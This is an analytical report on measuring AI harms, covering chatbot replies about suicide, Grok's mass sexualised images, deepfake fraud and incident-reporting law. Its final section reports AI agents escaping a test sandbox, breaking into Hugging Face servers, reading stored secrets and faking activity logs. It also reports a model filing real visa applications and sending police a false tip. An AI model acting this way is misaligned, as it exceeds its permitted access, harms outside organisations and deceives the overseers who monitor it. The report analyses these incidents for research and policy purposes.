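| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 3% | 42% fewer |

The 9% is ChatGPT's failure rate on cases that OpenAI deliberately chose because they were hard, not its failure rate in real conversations about suicide. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built the two newer test sets, on mental health and emotional reliance, around conversations that its existing models handled badly. That choice also tends to exaggerate progress, because the old model starts with a low score by design. On psychosis and mania, undesired replies fell by 89% in the test but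 by an estimated 65% in real use.

The clinicians often disagreed about which replies were acceptable. Their agreement ranged from 71% to 77%, which is less impressive than it sounds. If two clinicians each approved 80% of replies at random, they would still agree 68% of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The 0.15% is uncertain for a different reason. OpenAI warns that a detector for something so rare will produce some false alarms if it is to find most of the real cases. For example, suppose that 1,000 of every million users discuss a suicide plan, and a detector finds 800 of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 700 people. It would flag 1,500 users in total, or 0.15%, when the true figure was 0.10%, and nearly half of those flagged would be people who had not discussed a plan.

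Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT made anyone more likely to die. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people in danger. The figures can show how many people safer replies could help and, if the measurement stays the same, whether replies are improving.

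OpenAI gave no absolute percentage for GPT-4o, the default model during most of the period that the early lawsuits cover. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 60% of its replies to such conversations were undesired, and they use that estimate to calculate how many harmful conversations occur in a year. It is very uncertain. If the clinicians' 52% reduction applied to the automated test, GPT-4o's share would be about 19%:

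9 ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 19

Other companies have published less. In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of simulated multi-message conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, so their scores can't be used to compare Claude with ChatGPT. As of May 2026, Google had not released a figure for how many Gemini users have conversations about suicide or self-harm, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

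### Why a bad reply does not prove causation

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose family is among the San Francisco plaintiffs, told ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life. According to the complaint, the chatbot answered with an affectionate farewell that praised him. This was clearly a terrible reply, but the log alone is not enough to establish causation under the but-for test, which depends on whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently.

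People often turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, so despair can cause the conversations as well as result from them. The chat log also omits most of the person's life, including illness, bullying, earlier suicide attempts and what friends said that day.

Some chat logs are much stronger evidence than others that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Suppose a user writes that she will tell her sister everything tonight, the chatbot persuades her not to, and she dies by suicide a few hours later. It is reasonable to think the chatbot contributed, because it interrupted a specific plan to get help. The evidence would be weaker if she had firmly decided to end her life before opening the app and the chatbot had merely failed to object.

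Evidence about populations answers a different question, which is how many more or fewer deaths occur because people use chatbots. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 similar people would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot, and that 15 in 100,000 die with one. The risk is 1.5 times as high, and if the chatbot never prevents a death, the share of the 15 deaths that it caused is

(1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5 = 1/3

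Five of the 15 people would have lived, but the statistics cannot show which five. Civil courts usually ask whether causation is more likely than not. On this evidence alone, the probability of causation in each family's case would be one in three. The risk would have to be double the baseline for that probability to reach one half. Details in a particular chat log could raise or lower the probability.

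Like the triage model and the robotaxis, a chatbot could prevent more deaths than it causes. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis must subtract the harm that AI prevents from the harm it causes. Lawsuits are a poor source of evidence on prevented harm, because people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no grounds to sue.

### Evidence from trials and patient records

The best-known experiment on ordinary chatbot use is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use a chatbot for four weeks by text or in one of two voice modes, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people. But the researchers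 did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to chat more. The experiment also could not compare users with non-users, because everyone had a chatbot.

The evidence on delusions comes mainly from tests of chatbots and reports about patients. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each, in which a simulated user became increasingly delusional. The models tended to confirm the delusions, and in about 40% of the conversations they never suggested getting help or otherwise intervened. This is good evidence that the models of 2025 gave dangerous replies, but not that the replies made anyone ill, because the users were simulated.

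For *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 people in a Danish psychiatric service. They found 38 whose notes suggested that a chatbot might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots. It could also be lower, because a patient who is becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot about delusions that would have worsened anyway.

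The evidence of benefit comes from a stronger design. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot they had built for therapy. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it, on a 27-point scale. Because participants were assigned at random, Therabot probably caused the difference. The result does not readily apply to ChatGPT or Character.AI, because clinical experts helped to develop Therabot and staff monitored its conversations. A benefit is also easier to show against a waiting list than against another treatment.

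None of these studies was large enough to measure an effect on suicide deaths. It would be unethical to assign people to a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but a company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users before extending it to the rest. Suppose that 14 in 100,000 users die by suicide in a year, which is roughly the US rate, and that the safeguard would reduce this by a fifth, to 11.2. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

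7.84 × (0.00014 + 0.000112) ÷ (0.00014 − 0.000112)² ≈ 2,500,000 people

ChatGPT has more than enough users for such a trial. Linking accounts to death records without violating users' privacy would be harder. Emergency hospital visits for self-harm are more common than suicides, so a trial that counted those visits could be smaller.

If a company has released a safer model in some regions a few weeks before others, researchers could also check whether hospital visits fell there first. In countries with good health registers, they could compare a patient's chatbot use in the week before a suicide attempt with their use in earlier weeks. This would rule out lasting differences between people, such as a long history of depression, but not a sudden crisis that led to both heavier chatbot use and the attempt.

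## Sexual images and fraud made with generative AI

Some people use generative AI, which produces text, pictures, audio and video on request, to humiliate or defraud others. A faked sexual image harms the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake, but fraud works only if the victim is deceived. Researchers can sample and count public images, but AI fraud is harder to measure because victims may never learn whether AI was involved.

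### Grok's images on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to undress women and children in photos or show them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that simple requests were enough to get these images.

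Abusers previously had to make fake nudes with a separate app or website and then spread them elsewhere. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok combined these steps in a single public post.

Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

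### Three million images from a sample of 20,000

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying the same share to all the images gives

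12,995/20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 3,000,000

A random sample of this size is large enough for a precise estimate. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percentage points, which is about 30,000 images.

The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images. CCDH extrapolated these to 23,338, but sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that there were "at least" 23,000 such images, but that figure is in the middle of the range.

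The estimate of 3 million images depends much more on the definition of "sexualised" than on sampling error. CCDH counted images of people in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That definition could include an image of a man who asked to see himself in swimming trunks. CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the requests or original photos, or determined whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual.

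Other researchers used different definitions and dates.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
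| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations, 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests for intimate images of a real person that Grok fulfilled | 3% |

The New York Times figure corresponds to about 1.8 million images. It is lower than CCDH's partly because it covers only women and the reporters chose a conservative method. AI Forensics also found that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be under 18, four times CCDH's share, but its figure includes fully dressed children.

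Copyleaks, which sells AI-detection software, reported about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH's total averages 190 a minute. Copyleaks called its figure conservative and counted only the images it observed, so the figure is not an estimate for all of X.

CIR's *Grok'd* analysed 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72% concerned images of women. The sample included only abusive requests, so it shows whom abusers targeted but not what share of all requests were abusive.

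### What the 3% leaves out

Fontana and colleagues collected their data after X had restricted Grok. They used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies at random times and save the latest conversations, about 2 million in total. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as abusive, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them.

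The reviewer rejected 42% of the model's flags, so relying on the model alone would have made the count far too high. Only one person reviewed the flags, to limit how many people saw disturbing images. In an earlier test on 200 conversations, three of the researchers agreed substantially but sometimes disagreed about matters such as whether a picture showed a real person and whether it was intimate.

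Consent was harder to check, because someone can falsely claim to be the person in a photo, and a user who asks for an image of somebody else may have permission. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the photo. Excluding these cases lowers the share from 3.05% to 2.94%.

The true share could be higher than 3%. The reviewer did not check the 47,398 conversations that the model had not flagged. The model's scores in the 200-conversation test are what one would expect if it had missed one abusive case among 100 unflagged ones. If it missed 1% of all the unflagged conversations, that would add 474 cases:

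(1,526 + 474) ÷ 50,041 ≈ 4%

One missed case is too little evidence to correct the estimate with confidence, but it shows how a small error rate can matter when most cases are negative. Some of the missing images may also have been abusive, since X or the users could have deleted them for that reason. If all 1,436 conversations with missing images were abusive, the original share would rise to 5.8%.

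A few people made many of the requests, with nine users accounting for a fifth of the confirmed cases. About 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women.

### X's restrictions and the regulators' response

X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. CCDH found that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January.

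The restrictions had some effect. AI Forensics reports that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The difference between CCDH's 65% and the later study's 3% is weaker evidence, because those two studies counted different things.

But the changes did not stop the abuse. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that Grok's separate app continued to undress real people. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented.

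Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January, and authorities in France, California and elsewhere opened investigations. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction and announced that its staff would test Grok on X using their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law, but it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

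The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. EU law requires very large platforms to publish such assessments each year. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three reports, and that in one it rated the spread of child abuse imagery a "low risk item".

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems built to make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse imagery, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. When negotiators agreed on the ban in May, Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported that it would also cover systems without reasonable safeguards against such uses. The safeguard requirement matters for general-purpose chatbots because their developers can say they did not build them to make such images.

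### Child abuse imagery and school cases

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count is a minimum because it includes only videos that the public reported or the charity's analysts found. It can also rise because analysts search in new places, but that is unlikely to explain an increase this large, and video generators improved greatly during the year.

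In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports from technology companies, recorded 67,000 reports linked to AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had submitted the vast majority of the 2025 reports, which concerned abuse images it found when scanning data intended for training AI. The rise therefore does not show that people made 15 times as many abuse images with AI.

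School cases mostly become known through local news. Atherton lists seven that the AI Incident Database added between November 2025 and January 2026, five of them in the United States. Single entries in the database cover cases of very different scale. One covers a case in Zacatecas, Mexico, where someone reportedly made and sold sexual images of at least 400 minors. Another covers a Glasgow man who allegedly made fake nudes of one former classmate. Grok's sexualised replies on X share a single main entry, number 1329.

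Surveys can include victims who never went to the police or a newspaper. Based on household surveys of children aged 12 to 17, UNICEF reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. In some of the countries, as many as one in 25 children were affected.

When real victims are rare, a few children who misunderstand the question can greatly inflate a survey's result, just as false alarms can inflate OpenAI's estimates. Children who are too ashamed to answer honestly, or who don't know that an image exists, lower the result.

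Survey results also depend on whether respondents are asked about themselves or about people they know. Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in 2024. One in 17 said they had been a victim of a deepfake nude, and one in eight said they knew someone who had been. The second figure cannot be used to count victims, because a hundred pupils at one school may all know the same victim.

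### Why a fake image is harmful

People who saw Grok's pictures on X could tell that Grok had made them, but this did not protect the people depicted. Conger and colleagues report that on 5 January one woman demanded that a sexualised image of her be deleted and wrote that she had not given permission. A "made with AI" label could protect someone from a fake investment advert, but it would not have solved her problem.

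Sexual images made with AI harm the person depicted by sexualising her without her consent and exposing her to whoever sees them. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people affected by image-based sexual abuse, who described immediate distress, isolation and broken relationships. That research also covers abuse with real photographs, so it is only indirect evidence about AI images. But classmates can humiliate a girl with a picture they know is fake, and she cannot be sure it will ever disappear.

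The hardest case is a nonconsensual sexual image that its maker keeps private and the person depicted never discovers. Making it violates her right to decide whether anyone creates such a picture of her, so a researcher can record a violation without assuming psychological harm. One could argue that the image harms her no more than a sexual fantasy would, since her life goes on as before. Unlike a fantasy, a file can leak, but this is a weaker reply because a leak that has not happened is only a risk.

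Lawmakers disagree about this case. AI Forensics criticises an EU directive that requires countries to criminalise sexual fakes only if the maker shares them widely. The group also argues that laws limited to sexually explicit pictures are too narrow, because removing a Muslim woman's hijab in an image can also violate her dignity. CCDH's definition would usually exclude that image, but could include a harmless picture of somebody at the beach.

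Child abuse imagery that shows no real child can still cause harm, because investigators may spend time looking for a victim who does not exist while real children wait for help.

### The Arup transfer

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer (CFO) and asked for a secret transaction. According to Hong Kong police, the employee suspected a scam until a video call appeared to show the CFO and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) and discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

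Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images. The evidence that AI contributed to the loss is unusually strong, because the employee doubted the message and paid only after the call. The fraud would probably have failed without the fakes. It would probably also have failed if a rule had required someone to phone head office before the first transfer.

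In most recorded cases, it is less clear how much AI contributed to the harm. In Sweden, 5,000 people lost 500 million kronor, an average of 100,000 each, to fraudulent investment adverts with purported deepfakes, according to the AI Incident Database. Fake celebrity endorsements existed long before generative AI, so some of these people might have lost their money even if the adverts had used an ordinary photograph and an invented quotation.

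### Official losses and hidden uses of AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted complaints that mentioned AI for the first time in its report for 2025. It received more than 22,000 of them, with losses of about $893 million. Total reported losses were about $20.9 billion, so the share linked to AI was

0.893 ÷ 20.9 ≈ 4%

This is the share of losses in which a complaint mentioned AI, not the share that AI caused. A victim who hears a relative's voice on the phone usually has no recording that police could analyse to tell whether the caller used a voice clone or imitated the relative over a bad line. Written messages are even harder to attribute, because an email written by a chatbot can look the same as one written by a fluent criminal. By the time someone reports a romance scam, the account and its photos may be gone.

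These mistakes can make an official total too low or too high. Suppose that police receive 1,000 fraud complaints and that criminals used AI in 200 of the cases. Victims recognise it in 30% of those and wrongly suspect it in 5% of the others. The number of complaints that mention AI is

200 × 0.3 + 800 × 0.05 = 100

which is half the true figure. If criminals used AI in only 40 cases and victims made the same mistakes, the number would be

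40 × 0.3 + 960 × 0.05 = 60

which is too high by half. The FBI's total could also rise simply because more people have heard of deepfakes and begin to suspect them.

Measuring fraud by the money lost adds another bias. If a criminal used AI to translate one message in a fraud that would have succeeded anyway, counting the full loss exaggerates AI's effect. But many victims never report a fraud, so the total leaves out their losses, whether or not AI was involved.

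Platforms could fill some of these gaps, because they hold the adverts and know how many people saw them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, found that millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of views in the EU. The Commission also says Meta did not sufficiently assess tactics that include adverts with AI-made impersonations of public figures. But the view count covers scam adverts of every kind, and one person can account for many views without losing any money. Meta can still contest the finding.

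### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On this account, the AI system was part of what the thieves attacked, whereas in the Arup case criminals used AI to deceive someone.

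The AI tool is *implicated* because the hackers used it to carry out the theft. It *contributed to* the loss under the but-for test only if they could not have stolen the money without it. One new step can be essential even though, as Segal points out, the other steps needed no AI. But if the hackers had another way in, the tool may have made little difference. The public accounts do not show whether they had one, so "implicated" is the safest description.

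The choice greatly affects totals. If a researcher counted the whole theft as a loss due to AI, this one case would be about seven times all the AI-linked losses the FBI recorded for 2025.

### Choosing a source of evidence

Each way of collecting data suits a different question.

| Source | What it can measure well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | How many people say they were harmed, including those who told nobody else | People may misunderstand questions or not know that AI was involved |
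| Platform data | How much harmful material a service carried and how many people saw it | Shows little about what happened to victims, and companies control access |
| Police reports | Reported crimes and the money lost | Many victims never report, and few can identify AI |
| News reports | How a particular case happened | Journalists favour unusual, large or famous cases |

News reports show especially clearly which tricks are spreading. Of the 109 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026, 22 were scams or consumer fraud using synthetic media and 11 involved synthetic sexual abuse or harassment, according to Atherton. Several of the fraud entries came from a targeted search of Balkan news sources, so these counts do not show that fraud is twice as common. Many of the incident titles also include the word "purportedly" because the reports did not establish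 that AI made the material.

The Grok studies were possible because the chatbot posted its pictures in public. Researchers cannot sample images made in private apps this way, and even public data can be hard to obtain. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked a research project by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch on non-consensual sexual images. A regulator with legal powers could require a company to provide a random sample of private outputs, with identities removed, and have trained reviewers classify them. For fraud, police could examine the surviving messages and recordings from a random sample of complaints. This would give a better estimate of the share of fraud that involves AI than asking every victim to guess.

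## AI agents that breached outside systems, and the laws on reporting incidents

An AI *agent* is a model that takes actions by itself, such as running code or filling in web forms, to complete a task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. No human criminal was involved, unlike in the Arup and Binance thefts, and nobody had told the agents to attack the company. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications on a live US government website. Most of the evidence about both cases comes from the developers, and the law did not always require them to report what happened.

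### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack, and had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work without internet access. They got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. Many of the agents were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking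 Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services. About 700 agents joined the attack, Mission Local reported. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

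Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual activity. The team connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. One of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant the earlier incident was. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight.

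Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the nonprofits agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. There is therefore no independent account of what the company knew in May.

OpenAI paused some training, delayed the release of its Astra model and began requiring monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

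Other disclosures followed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August while preparing records for METR. In all four cases the model had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked outside systems during testing.

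### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. A State Department official told Axios that the department processed none of them and that nobody had compromised its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

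Anthropic informed the department on 8 October and published an account the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

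In the same account, Anthropic said that a model had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide. The model sent the tip in July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

### Which events caused harm

The Hugging Face breach was a realised harm because the company lost control of its servers and private code, and had to investigate and repair the damage. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May was, by itself, a hazard.

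The visa applications are best classed as a near miss. If officials had processed them, they would at least have wasted time on applications that nobody had meant to make. The case fits the AI Incident Database's rule that something outside the system must prevent the harm, because the harm was avoided by the department not processing the applications rather than by the model correcting itself. Under the OECD's definitions, the case would be a hazard. The Philadelphia tip caused a small realised harm if detectives spent time on it.

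Hugging Face wrote that its breach matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In 2024, eight members of Congress called the concerns behind a California AI safety bill "hypothetical". The breach shows that agents can attack a real company without a person directing them.

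The breach also bears on predictions that developers will lose control of AI systems, and that systems with very different goals will seek access and resources because these help with almost any goal. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials for the group. But OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had removed safeguards. In later tests, ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The breach is therefore much better evidence of what agents can do than of how often released products would do it.

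The visa applications are relevant to an older and less dramatic prediction that a system will complete its task in a way its developer did not intend. The model submitted them through a public form, which required no hacking skill.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

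- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Sidhu and colleagues explain that Article 73 of the Act sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. These deadlines apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as software for hiring or credit assessment. Article 55 sets a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025).

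The EU changed the timetable in July 2026. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III. That excludes Article 73, which is in a different chapter, but includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73's deadlines will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

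The EU did not delay Article 55, which requires developers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice repeats the 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines and allows 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

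OpenAI has signed the code, and the Hugging Face breach fits the code's five-day category well. OpenAI's legal duty to report the breach is less certain. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, while the model mainly responsible was never released. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI did not describe that model as unreleased.

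OpenAI told the Commission in any case. Officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had done so before going public, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up "more formally", so the contact does not prove that the breach met the legal definition. Notifying the EU also carries limited legal risk, because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

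OpenAI later filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki where its agents had exchanged about 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers discovered the posts, and nobody has shown that they caused measurable harm. TNW notes that the code has no obvious deadline for such a case.

### Why California's threshold was not met

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

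1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

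Jonathan Snow, a state official, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". The first three triggers clearly do not apply, because although OpenAI lost control of its agents, nobody was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic.

The fourth is more debatable. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion may not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state could still reasonably conclude that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

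The outcomes in the EU and California differed mainly because the EU's rules cover serious harm to property and its code lists cybersecurity breaches, while most of California's reporting triggers require physical injury or catastrophe. OpenAI could also notify the Commission without first deciding whether it had to. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the breach, and that investigation does not depend on whether the breach met SB 53's reporting threshold.

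New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition, so it would probably give the same result. An earlier version of the act referred to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), the act also creates an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law.

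### The White House demand

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

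Later that month, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with more precise terms. Hoefer explains that a *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. Such actions count even if they affect nobody outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The visa applications are therefore probably a control incident, though only a near miss in terms of harm.

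| Rules | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Probably covered, though the unreleased model raises doubts | Probably not covered | Relevant data belong in reports on serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered, according to the state | Not covered | Only some cases of deception |
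| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not covered | Not covered | Only some cases of deception |
| White House demand | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Federal guidance (voluntary) | Control incident | Probably a control incident | Included |

### Whether companies should report near misses

The main argument for reporting near misses is that they reveal a weakness before it causes serious harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that mandatory rules cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases.

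The Hugging Face breach supports this argument. Staff saw an agent reach the internet about six weeks before the attack. A duty to report that event might have forced someone senior to ask what it meant, but it would not necessarily have prevented the breach, because a report helps only if somebody recognises the danger and acts on it. Later disclosures also support the argument, since Anthropic found its own break-ins only when it went back through its records.

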